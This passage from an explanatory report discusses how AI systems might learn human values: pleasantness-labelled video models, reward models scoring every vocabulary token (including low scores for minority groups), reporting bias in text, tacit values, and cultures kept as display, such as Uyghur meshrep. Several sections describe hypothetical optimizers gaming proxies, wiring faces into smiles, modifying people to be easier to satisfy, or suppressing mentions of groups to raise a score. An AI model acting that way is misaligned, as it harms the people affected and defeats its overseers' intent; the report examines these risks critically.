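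These labels are only distantly related to how good a life is. The instructions asked workers which clip they thought other workers would find more pleasant, so the model learns from guesses about strangers' reactions to a few seconds of silent video. Mazeika and colleagues treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing and call pleasure the least contentious intrinsic good. A hedonist could accept that, but would still want to know what happens after the clip ends. For anyone else, the woman with simulated friends is a problem, because a clip of her laughing with them would be just as pleasant to watch as a clip of her laughing with real friends.

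The researchers acknowledge most of this. Their workers were mainly American, and the datasets don't account for differences in culture or personality, so the researchers discourage using the labels in deployed products. They also recognize that a model that predicts emotions could make persuasion or addictive content more effective, but they hope for the opposite. Video recommenders already optimize watch time and engagement, and envy and anger can keep people watching. The researchers argue that a powerful AI system that maximized such proxies might erode wellbeing, so better proxies would help.

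A pleasantness score is probably a better target than watch time. But the model's accuracy was measured on clips that people had already filmed and posted. Nobody searched for scenes that would get the highest possible score, so the accuracy figures don't show how the model would perform as a target.

Mazeika and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems the goal of emotional variety, or "emodiversity", which they hope would make a future of mindless stimulation less likely. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the response to a clip that go to each emotion, the clip's emodiversity is *e*^(−Σ *p* ln *p*). A clip that evokes only one emotion scores 1, and a clip that evokes four equally scores 4. At first, this goal looks like an answer to Yudkowsky's example of people reliving one perfect moment forever.

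The formula pools the responses of different viewers. If a quarter of the audience feels only awe, a quarter only amusement, a quarter only calm and a quarter only romance, the score is still 4, even though each person felt one emotion. A system that optimized this score could therefore keep each person in a single emotion indefinitely, as long as the emotion varied between people. Avoiding that would require following each person's emotions over time, which isn't possible with 14-second clips.

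### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from pairs of answers, much as the video model learns from pairs of clips, so they are a good way to see which answers such a model scores highly when the options aren't limited to sensible ones. Besides searching for longer strings, Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models, with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 possible answers, including words in many languages, emoji and scraps of computer code.

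The entries at the top of the list are mostly pleasant. One model's top entries included "LOVE", "felicity", "HOPE" and "sonder", a word for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first, ahead of "LOVE", "LIFE" and "CONNECTION". Both models rank highly on the same benchmark, but a system that took the first model's values to an extreme might produce a very different world from one that did the same with the second's.

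The first model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks". The second gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but "homosexuals" came second to last, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that people reject, so the models learn to give low scores to the words as well as the abuse.

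To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On average, tau was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. If ties are ignored, a model and the humans put a random pair in the same order about 65 percent of the time, and two models did so about 78 percent of the time.

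Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" around 17th, while the models on average ranked both around 320th. The gap was far larger for "Black people", which ranked around 200th among people and around 6,600th among models. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

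Some of the disagreement is probably unimportant. Visitors to a website that ranks everything are not a representative sample of humanity. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. A one-word answer gives a reward model very little information, and a word such as "homosexuals" is a strange answer to the question regardless of one's view of gay people. Christian and colleagues also say they don't know how much of this carries over to a finished chatbot, whose developers normally penalize it for straying too far from the original model.

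The low scores for these groups are harder to explain away. "Homosexuals" is no stranger an answer than thousands of other plural nouns, yet it scored lower than almost all of them. If a system used such a model to judge how well the world was going, it could raise its score slightly by making sure nobody mentioned certain people. This could happen without the developers intending it, and an ordinary test of helpfulness might never reveal it.

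The models also had an odd bias toward common words. On the original question, eight of the ten gave higher scores to words that appear more often in English, and five still did after the researchers allowed for positive words tending to be more common. A word's frequency shouldn't affect its score in a model of what people prefer. Christian and colleagues think the bias may come from the language model that developers start with when they build a reward model.

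### Repairing the model

The obvious repair is to have people label the strange outcomes that score too high, then retrain the model. This can work well if the search takes place on a computer, where people can inspect a molecular smiley or a string of text claiming success before anything depends on it. But people have to recognize the mistake. They would reject the string, but they might well approve of a clip of contented people whose contentment is fake.

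Even known mistakes in reward models can be hard to fix. Christian and colleagues report that reward models are biased towards long answers even when developers balance answer length in the training data, though later methods had more promising results.

Another option is to use several reward models and accept only outcomes that all of them score highly. This helps when the models make different mistakes, and it would rule out "Sports bra". But reward models built from the same language model tend to share its quirks, and even models built from different language models gave low scores to minority groups. A search against the whole group would still find the mistakes the models share.

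In 2004, Hibbard proposed making the repair permanent. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it currently recognized as human agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be reinforced by happiness as the first set currently defined it. This is better than a fixed recognizer because people can correct it as the world changes. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would optimize for agreement too, and would end up making huge numbers of things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The design is also circular, because if the recognizer mistakes something for a human, that thing's agreement or disagreement counts in training the recognizer.

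Suppose these repairs succeed and the recognizer never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, he thought, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles, much like the grins in Bostrom's example. Hibbard can reply that he wanted happiness rather than smiles, and by 2008 he was proposing that machines value people's "long-term life satisfaction".

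But Hibbard himself found a fault in that version in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but now considered it moot. The true error, he wrote, was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. A perfect recognizer would not prevent this, because the modified people really would be satisfied. Such a machine would have an incentive to remove the would-be doctor's ambition deliberately.

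## What people leave unsaid in the text that models learn from

Wellbeing models learn from labels that people gave at a researcher's request, while language models learn most of what they know about human life from text that people wrote for one another, about whatever seemed worth writing down. Writers skip what their readers already know, so this text may leave out some of what makes an ordinary life good because it seemed too obvious to mention. An AI system that gets its values from the text could miss those things, even though people have written about what they care about for thousands of years.

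### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often people write about things with how often those things happen, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text.

| Over-reported | Mentions | Under-reported | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
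| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| Plane crashes | 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes | 269,158 |

Crashes are the easiest example to check against real counts. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

This mismatch comes from reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what is obvious, so how often something appears in text misrepresents how often it happens. Counting single words is a crude way to measure this bias, because a count of "breathed" leaves out "breathing". But "inhaled" also appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled", though people do both about equally often.

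Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias mainly through the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity with unspoken rules. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, and they don't add that they owned a book after paying for it. Speakers also want to be interesting, which is one reason they mention plane crashes so often. Some knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, hardly ever appears in writing because children learn it before they can talk.

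### Whether larger models get past it

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models inherit this sort of distortion. They paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with phrase counts and with the predictions of models such as GPT-2.

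Writers have the least reason to mention the colour of things that are nearly always one colour, such as carrots. In the books, a colour word preceded about 6 percent of mentions of such objects, compared with 20 percent for things like shirts and cars. For the one-colour objects, the models' guesses correlated more closely with the phrase counts (0.63 on average) than with people's ratings (0.40). After the same brief training on colours, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, did better than the text-only models. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone has an inherent limit.

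About a year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. For one-colour objects, phrase counts alone give the right colour 43.9 percent of the time, and none of the smaller models had beaten that. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3 percent and Google's PaLM reached 80.8 percent. Without examples, they scored 71.2 and 53.0 percent. With the examples, the largest models also agreed with people more closely than with the phrase counts, the opposite of what Paik and colleagues had found.

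Liu and colleagues aren't sure how the models do it. The counts covered only colour words followed directly by an object, so they may have missed clues in longer passages. For example, someone who writes that the bananas were "still green" implies that ripe bananas are a different colour.

Events are harder for models than colours. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave models pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. One version is impossible in some pairs (a laptop buys a teacher) and only unlikely in others (a boy tutors his nanny). Guessing would score 50 percent.

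The five models averaged 96 percent on the impossible events and 78 percent on the unlikely ones. People scored 100 and 95 percent, but the researchers had excluded participants who didn't clearly distinguish impossible events from possible ones, which partly explains the perfect score. Three of the five models assigned a higher probability to a child scolding a principal than to a principal scolding a child.

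Reporting bias is one possible explanation. People write about unlikely events far more often than they happen, so a model's training text contains many of them but almost no sentences about laptops buying teachers. Kauf and colleagues also consider a grammatical explanation, that models learn which verbs need a living subject, which would rule out the laptop but not the boy. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, scored 84 percent. Even the easier distinction may be less reliable than those scores suggest, since *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models don't reliably tell impossible events from improbable ones.

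The most pessimistic result about scale comes from models that learn from pictures and captions together. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a set of about two billion captioned images from the web, for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". They checked a sample by hand to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25", and estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions described where one thing was in relation to another. For comparison, 3.2 percent contain the word "black". Captions describing what was missing from a picture, or what came before or after it, were about as rare as the spatial ones.

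Open models scored an average of 54 points below people on tests of these skills and of counting. Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 models from the OpenCLIP family that differed in size and amount of training data. Scale didn't help with position or the order of events, and it barely helped with negation. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

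The title is broader than the evidence, because the scaling test covers only one model family. Several other systems scored above 90 percent on position, including one open model at 98.3 percent. Their developers don't fully disclose the training data, so it is hard to know whether these scores come from scale or from a deliberate effort to collect better captions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can recognize. The finding about captions should hold up longer, since a larger dataset doesn't make people more likely to write phrases like "to the left of the dog".

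But people will include this information if asked. Kamath and colleagues had paid participants describe the same 100 images under different instructions. The table shows how many captions per hundred contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Include counts and positions, among other things | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
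| Include all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Asking for longer captions didn't have the same effect. Participants who had to write at least 50 words gave about twice as many counts and positions, but still no negations and nothing about before or after.

Training on richer data helped somewhat. The researchers mixed an existing set of counting questions into a model's training data until 39 percent of the examples involved counting, the same share that their own instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent. The real test would be to train a model from scratch on captions written to their instructions, but they didn't have the resources to do this.

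Whether scale overcomes an omission probably depends on whether the missing fact can be inferred from other text, which would reconcile the results on colour and position. Writers who never mention that bananas are yellow still leave many hints of it, and a large enough model can combine them. But if a caption doesn't mention that the cat was left of the dog, the model won't find that fact elsewhere on the web.

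### From facts to values

All these experiments concern facts and perception. None of them tests whether a model has learned what people value. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People write mostly about what is unusual, disputed or admired.
2. Some of what makes lives good is constant, uncontroversial and unglamorous.
3. So people seldom write about it.
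4. A system that learns what matters from text will give too little weight to what the text seldom mentions.
5. So it will give too little weight to these constant goods, and may sacrifice them when it optimizes.

Tacit values are things people care about and act on but seldom state. For example, an old man might have coffee at the same café every morning, and the owner would ring his daughter if he didn't turn up. Neither he nor the owner would list this among the things the café provides, and the online reviews discuss only the coffee. A system that redesigned the street based on those reviews might install an excellent coffee machine, keep the wooden chairs and remove the owner. The old man would still come every morning, and he might still give the café five stars, even though he had lost someone who would check on him.

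Gordon and Van Durme themselves cast doubt on the first premise by suggesting that people are more likely to report something the more they value it, even when it is unsurprising. After a forest fire, for example, reporters count the homes and people harmed, and few readers ask about the chipmunks. If they're right, text may be a much better guide to what people value than to how often things happen. A system trained on millions of mentions of murder would badly overestimate how common it is, but would correctly learn that people don't want to be killed.

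The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which requires some goods to be so reliable that nobody has a reason to mention them, even though they are important. Such goods surely exist, but examples are hard to give because a good that is easy to name has usually appeared in print.

The fourth premise is doubtful too. Smaller models' answers about colour followed how often phrases appeared in text, but the largest models' answers didn't, so a rarely mentioned good needn't get a low weight. The size of the error also matters. In the earlier example of four goods, giving friendship half its proper weight did much less harm than leaving it out, so underweighting tacit values might be tolerable. The argument is alarming if a system learns nothing about some essential good, as in Yudkowsky's example of a perfect moment that repeats endlessly because boredom was left out.

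### Knowing more than one can tell

Grice's maxim explains why people don't bother to state some things, but people also know things they can't state even when they try. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to explain how.

The political scientist James C. Scott applied a similar idea to governments and large organisations in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word "metis" for the practical knowledge people gain by doing something in a particular place. Official rules leave most of it out, which is why workers can halt a business by following every rule exactly.

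Scott's best-known case is German forestry. Foresters who measured a forest by its timber cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the foresters' tables.

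This makes the remedy that worked for captions look less promising for values. Kamath and colleagues got people to mention what was absent from a picture by asking them to. But if you ask a good nurse how she can tell that a patient is about to get worse, she may not know. The study's participants also supplied little beyond what the instructions requested, so someone collecting values would have to know which ones were missing to ask about them.

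But Polanyi's examples concern skills, and a value can be easier to put into words than a skill. I can't explain how I recognise my friend, but I can say that I'd be sorry never to see her again. Still, people seem to be bad at listing in advance what they would miss. Someone who has looked forward to retirement for years may be surprised to miss the dull conversations by the lift.

### What grief, complaint and fiction reveal

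The best reply to the argument is that that retired person will probably tell someone about it. People seldom praise what they always have, but they write a lot about it when they lose it. Widowers describe how quiet the house is. Tenants complain about landlords who let themselves in, and a reader could learn most of what matters about having a locked door from those complaints.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest the same trick for facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep more often. Such sentences reveal what is normal because the speaker treats it as too obvious to state. If a large model can learn that bananas are usually yellow from text that mentions green ones, it may also be able to learn about privacy from what people write after being spied on.

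*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) argues that language models inevitably absorb society's "unwritten code", meaning its tacit norms, implicit stereotypes and subtle conventions, and that researchers should use the models to bring this code into the open. The paper is mainly about bias. A prejudice that shapes how people write about each other will leave plenty of traces in text, but the owner's habit of noticing who hasn't come in might leave almost none.

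People also grieve or complain about losing a good only when somebody has lost it and noticed. They have written a great deal about bereavement, loneliness and prison, but they haven't had reason to grieve for goods that nobody has yet had the power to take away. A very capable optimizer might be the first thing able to remove those goods. People wouldn't complain about a loss that left them content either, so the would-be doctor who has forgotten her ambition won't write about losing it.

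Fiction fills part of this gap because novelists can invent losses. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society kept content by conditioning and a pleasant drug, and generations of readers have explained what they think is wrong with it. Those discussions provide a great deal of training text about this failure. But novelists can only write about losses they have thought of and can make interesting, and nobody has written much about a world exactly like ours except that café owners no longer notice who is missing.

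So the reply defeats the argument for most of the values that people would name if pressed. That leaves a smaller and more speculative set of goods that people haven't lost, haven't imagined losing and couldn't easily describe.

### A direct test on norms

The closest thing to a direct test supports the optimists. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged how appropriate behaviour was in 555 everyday scenarios and language models predicted the average judgment. In the first study, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any human participant did.

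Beating every individual is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because each person's answers include quirks that the average smooths out. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that unstated norms don't make it into text. Few people write down that you shouldn't sing at a job interview, and the model had no experience of interviews.

The models also made systematic errors, and different models tended to make the same ones. Shared omissions in the text they learned from would explain this, though similar training methods could too.

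The study has two limits as evidence about tacit values. Researchers had to think of the scenarios and write them down, so they would have left out any good that nobody thinks to mention. Appropriateness is also only part of what matters. Even if everyone agrees that it's appropriate for a café owner to call a missing customer's daughter, a planner can't learn from that how much would be lost if no owner were there to call. Broader tests of models' moral knowledge leave open whether a system that knows the right answer will act on it.

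### Teaching values with stories

If ordinary text leaves out the obvious, one solution is to commission text that includes it. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison imagine a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way may be to grab the medicine and leave. People know to wait in line and pay, but would hardly think to say so in the instructions.

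Riedl and Harrison propose asking many people to write short, simple stories about how such an errand normally goes. Software combines the stories into a map of the usual events and the orders in which they can happen. The robot then learns by trial and error, with rewards for actions that fit the map. Stealing the medicine doesn't appear in the stories, so the robot gets no reward for it.

This is a sensible way around Grice's maxim. A novelist would leave out the queue at the pharmacy unless something happened in it, but a person asked to describe a typical visit is much more likely to mention it. As with the captions, though, the method covers only the situations that somebody thought to ask about.

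The stories also record what people do more reliably than why they do it. People queue because pushing in would be unfair to those already waiting. A robot that earns reward for following the usual sequence of events is rewarded for queueing whether or not that is fair to anyone. This hardly matters in a pharmacy, but a system that managed a whole town in the same way could preserve every routine in the stories after the reasons for them had gone.

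Existing literature gives more of people's reasons, since characters in novels often explain themselves, but it also distorts how people behave. Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre, and novelists have obvious reasons to write about betrayal and murder. A system that learned about family life from novels might conclude that most families are hiding something. Commissioned stories are probably more accurate, though they are duller.

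### Whose lives people write about

Omissions also depend on who is writing, and about whom. The creator of Cyc, a project to build a database of common sense by hand, reported that it once concluded that everybody born before 1900 had been famous, because all the people from that period in its database were. Farm labourers and laundresses left far less behind, and employers, priests and courts wrote much of what survives about them.

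Adding more languages to the training data doesn't fix some omissions. Kamath and colleagues tested a model that had also learned from translations of non-English captions, and it did worse overall than the English-only version, with a small gain only on negation. They take this as evidence that speakers of every language leave out the same kinds of information. But they also cite research in which people from different cultures described different features of the same image, so more languages can still add information.

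For values, this suggests two problems. Some goods may be so basic that people everywhere leave them out of their writing. Others are obvious only within one community. Its members could describe them to outsiders but have had no reason to, or don't write at all. More text from that community would help with the second problem, provided its members write it.

People often don't write down what everyone around them already knows. Suppose an elderly farmer who can't read lives in a village with a famous harvest festival. An aid agency records her income and the size of her crop, and visitors post descriptions of the costumes and the dancing. Neither the agency nor the visitors know that neighbours also forgive one another's debts at the festival. She has never mentioned it, because everyone she talks to was there.

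## Cultures kept as display without living practice

An AI system asked to preserve the farmer's harvest festival would have only the visitors' descriptions to work from. It could reproduce the costumes and dancing every autumn for centuries while people no longer forgave each other's debts. Governments, museums and tourist companies have done similar things without AI for well over a century. They have kept the recognizable parts of cultures while the people who lived by those cultures lost much of the rest, sometimes because the government that kept those parts had banned the others.

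### What a recording lacks

A film of the whole festival, including the forgiving of debts, would lack most of what makes the festival a living practice. The villagers can change the festival or stop holding it. They take part for their own reasons, so one woman may come for the prayers and her brother for the beer. Children learn the festival from adults who take part in it. The festival also has consequences, since a family whose neighbours forgive its debts can buy seed in spring.

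Folklorization turns a practice into a fixed performance for outsiders, separate from its use by the people who lived it. A troupe folklorizes a harvest dance when it trims the dance to eight minutes and performs it at a hotel every Saturday. Museum preservation takes objects, texts and recordings out of use to protect them. Museums are usually open about this, and few people who see a costume in a glass case conclude that the village it came from is thriving.

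Staged authenticity is harder to spot. The sociologist Dean MacCannell's *Staged Authenticity* (1973) uses Erving Goffman's distinction between front regions, where people perform for an audience, and back regions, where they don't. Tourists try to get into back regions because they associate them with intimacy and genuine experience. MacCannell found that tourist settings often look like back regions but are not. For example, visitors might be shown a "family kitchen" where no family eats.

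An inspector who distrusts the Saturday show might ask to see the village on an ordinary day, but if the organizers' funding depends on her report, they have a reason to stage that day too.

Ordinary change in a tradition is different from all of these. If the villagers replace the brass band with a sound system, or drop the dance because their teenagers find it embarrassing, the festival looks less like the old film but is still theirs. A system that scored resemblance to the film would penalize the villagers and reward the hotel troupe.

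### Banned ceremonies and staged dances

In 1883 the US Office of Indian Affairs issued the Code of Indian Offenses. On reservations, it banned the sun dance, a major religious ceremony of the Plains peoples, along with other dances and many practices of traditional healers. Offenders could lose their food rations or go to jail. Buffalo Bill's Wild West show opened the same year and hired Native performers to do war dances for paying crowds, although the code banned such dances on reservations.

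The US government banned Native ceremonies until 1934. Museums were meanwhile collecting Native objects, partly because curators expected the cultures to die out. Some of these objects were carved war gods, which Zuni religious leaders in New Mexico place at outdoor shrines and leave to decay. Museums conserved the carvings for decades, preventing the decay the Zuni intended. Zuni leaders began asking for them back in 1978 and eventually recovered dozens. A 1990 law requires federally funded museums to return sacred objects to tribes with a valid claim.

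This case shows that a culture's objects can be preserved while its ceremonies are banned, but it fits the report's three-condition definition poorly. The officials who banned ceremonies and the curators who collected objects had different aims, and displaying the objects in museums was little evidence that Native people were doing well.

Soviet folk ensembles are a closer example. Official policy called for culture "national in form, socialist in content", so the state promoted each people's costumes, tunes and dances while controlling what they could express. Igor Moiseyev, a dancer and choreographer from the Bolshoi, founded the best-known ensemble in 1937. Its highly trained dancers performed polished versions of folk dances from across the Soviet Union. In the same decade, the state forced peasants onto collective farms and closed most of the churches whose feast days had given villages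 occasions to dance. Theatregoers in Moscow could watch a joyful village wedding on stage without learning anything about how villagers were living.

In the 1970s, older people in some villages still sang in styles that the official choirs had largely smoothed away, and the musician Dmitri Pokrovsky and his ensemble learned songs from them.

### A treaty for living heritage

In 2003 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, voted overwhelmingly for a Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, which includes oral traditions and social practices. Kurin (2007) writes in *Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage* that the convention aims to ensure this heritage survives and stays vital despite globalisation. The convention describes the heritage as something communities constantly recreate, so a perfect recording would not be enough to safeguard it.

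Governments nominate practices for UNESCO's lists, including one for practices in urgent need of safeguarding. A nomination has to show that the community took part as widely as possible and gave its free, prior and informed consent, but the government supplies the evidence. Governments also report on their own performance afterwards, as a 2023 UNESCO committee paper explains. If outsiders send UNESCO credible information about a problem, it shares the information with the government concerned and brings any response to the relevant committee, according to a statement quoted by the American broadcaster VOA. A community that its government has silenced therefore depends heavily on people abroad to report problems.

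### Muqam and meshrep

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is in north-western China. Muqam is widely regarded as their classical music. UNESCO proclaimed it a masterpiece in 2005 and added it to the convention's main list in 2008. Meshrep are community gatherings with food, music, jokes and an informal court. UNESCO added them to the convention's list for urgent safeguarding in 2010.

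*The Complicity of Heritage* (Harris and Elkun, 2023) describes what happened to both. Rachel Harris is an ethnomusicologist at SOAS in London, but the publisher, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, is an advocacy group. Much of the evidence comes from exiles and news reports, and outsiders can rarely check it in person.

In the mid-1990s, Uyghur activists in the city of Ghulja revived meshrep to draw young men away from alcohol and drugs. The authorities suppressed the movement, and in 1997 police shot at protesters there. A senior regional official then said that "healthy" meshrep enriched people's recreation and that separatists used "unhealthy" ones. The exile Tahir Imin said that after the UNESCO listing, ordinary people could no longer organize meshrep, and local governments paid 100,000 yuan for the right to hold a televised one. In 2014, officials in one county organized meshrep with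 compulsory public dancing to counter religious extremism. In 2017, the authorities detained 16 members of a meshrep group in Kashgar, 14 of whom later received prison sentences.

The compulsory dancing probably shows most clearly that a living practice needs people to take part by choice. There was music and a crowd, and the participants were even local, but they couldn't decline to come.

Muqam also survived mainly as performance. In 2022 the regional authorities announced the closure of 160 organizations that studied Uyghur culture, including the Muqam Research Association, but the state's Muqam Ensemble continued. The music grew out of gatherings of Sufis, who are Muslim mystics. The authorities have treated these gatherings as criminal since 2016. One exile told Harris and Elkun that police had warned a group of people for playing music at a friend's home. Another said that after the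 singer Sanubar Tursun came out of a detention camp, the government restored her grandfather's house as a museum of family culture. If so, the museum is almost exactly the kind of back region MacCannell described.

The Chinese government, by contrast, says its security measures are necessary to counter terrorism, and its state media report that muqam is well preserved and passed on. On a visit to the region in 2022, Xi Jinping called for better preservation of intangible heritage and of the traditional cultures of all ethnic groups. China Daily (2025) describes a "community-centered approach" to another Chinese tradition on the urgent list, in which practitioners, schools and officials work together. According to a Chinese report covered by LINE Today, the country has close to 870,000 intangible heritage resources.

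Some of this is compatible with what the exiles say. The regional government has supported muqam research and recording since the 1950s, and the troupes do perform. But a count of registered items or concerts measures only these visible signs, not whether neighbours are free to meet. The criticism also extends beyond one advocacy group. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity in the region and raised serious concerns about the counter-terrorism justification.

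The Uyghur case meets more of the definition than the others, since officials deliberately kept cheerful performances while suppressing the gatherings behind them. But they also destroyed many signs of Uyghur culture, including mosques, shrines and books, and by this account they suppressed meshrep because they understood what it did for a community. The case is therefore weak evidence about a system that mistakes the signs of a culture for the culture itself. It is better evidence about observers who make that mistake, because UNESCO still lists both practices as heritage that China protects. A seminar in The Tarim Network's *Meshrep (Pt. 3)* discusses how meshrep continue in Kazakhstan and elsewhere in Central Asia.

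### How a list changes what it protects

Listing a practice as heritage can change it even if nobody bans anything. *Intangible Heritage as Metacultural Production* (Kirshenblatt-Gimblett, 2014) uses "metacultural production" to describe how institutions create something new when they designate heritage. In an essay on UNESCO's list of masterpieces, Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argues that valuing, regulating and using a practice changes how the people identified with it, and everyone else, relate to it, and that what a particular community produces becomes the heritage of humanity.

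Imagine that UNESCO lists the harvest festival. The lead singer now has a title, a small grant and an official description of her songs. If her nephew wants to add an electric guitar, that is no longer only a family matter, because it might damage world heritage and endanger the grant. The villagers may start to hold the festival partly because it is on the list. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith, and the convention's own definition encourages change, but officials find it much easier to check that a song matches its description than that people still have their own reasons to sing it.

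Harris (2020), in *A Weekly Mäshräp to Tackle Extremism*, asks how music-making helps to create a community and how heritage programmes change that. These effects surely vary. Without her grant, the singer might not be able to stay in the village and teach her nephew.

### Performances that people make their own

In *Authenticity and Commoditization in Tourism* (1988), the sociologist Erik Cohen made the best-known case that selling a cultural product to tourists doesn't necessarily destroy its meaning for them or for locals. Performers may come to see a tourist show as an expression of who they are. A custom invented for visitors can become authentic over time, which Cohen called "emergent authenticity". He also pointed out that tourism often reaches a tradition already in decline, and that paying visitors may keep it alive.

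This is a serious objection to judging a culture by where its dances come from. If the hotel troupe's dancers start performing the harvest dance at their own weddings, it has become a living practice again, even in the eight-minute version. But the dancers in Cohen's argument can give their performance a new meaning and use it as they like. His argument is much less reassuring when somebody else sets the script or punishes people for staying away.

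Hawaii shows that a record can help people restart a practice. An 1896 law made English the language of instruction in schools, and by the early 1980s very few children spoke Hawaiian. Parents and teachers opened a Hawaiian-language preschool in 1984, and schools that taught in Hawaiian followed. Learners could use a large archive of Hawaiian-language newspapers, and hula teachers could study old chants in manuscripts and recordings. They also learned from elders, and hula had survived in families as well as in shows for tourists.

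So keeping the signs can be far better than keeping nothing. But the archive didn't help revive Hawaiian until there were Hawaiians who wanted their language back and were free to teach it. A population that had grown content without its language, like the would-be doctor who grew content without medicine, might never open the archive.

### How language models write about cultures

Language models learn about cultures largely from text, which introduces reporting bias. Several studies have examined how these models write about cultures when asked.

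Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models for stories on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition at work, for children of 193 nationalities. They wanted to know whether the culture shaped the story or whether the models put local names and foods into a generic plot. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, and it was nearly perfect on GPT-4o Mini's stories. Then they deleted the words most closely associated with each nationality until the classifier did no better than chance. They had to delete between 9 and 17 percent of the vocabulary, depending on the model. One phrase that remained, "there lived a young boy named" followed by a gap, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities.

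The percentages refer to distinct words, so they don't show how much of a typical story is local. After the deletions, GPT-4o Mini's stories for different nationalities shared only about 2 percent of their four-word sequences, but stories for the same nationality shared only about 2.5 percent. The method can't show whether two differently worded stories have the same plot. The researchers also had no human-written stories for comparison, and a person asked to write 193 such stories might well swap the names too.

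*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examines plot more directly, using 11,800 stories from GPT-4o Mini, 50 for each of 236 nationalities. In most of them, someone who lives in or returns to a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event. The model therefore often writes about tradition, but it tells the same story about it for nearly every country.

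*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) calls any narrow representation of a culture "flattening" and reserves "stereotyping" for representations reduced to a specific set of stereotypical descriptors. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, found both in stories about India. They showed stories by GPT-4 to 24 people from different regions. One objected that South Indians don't always drink filter coffee, and another that a story used a generic Indian name for Bengali floor art. Participants complained that the stories relied on markers visible to outsiders, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India".

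Bhagat and colleagues then had 108 people from 71 places in India check 540 stories written by six models and set in places the participants knew well. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. The count includes spelling mistakes and slips in the plot, and only one person checked each story, so these figures make the problem sound worse than it is. Cultural inaccuracies averaged 0.8 per English-language story. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.9 misrepresentations and a relatability rating of 4.1 out of 5, while Aya 32B, a model designed to be multicultural, averaged 7.8 misrepresentations and a rating of 2.7.

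The researchers also turned the errors into factual questions. On average, the models answered 76.9 percent correctly in English and 59.8 percent in Indian languages. Many of the errors therefore probably came from the models failing to use knowledge they had.

### When suggestions change what people write

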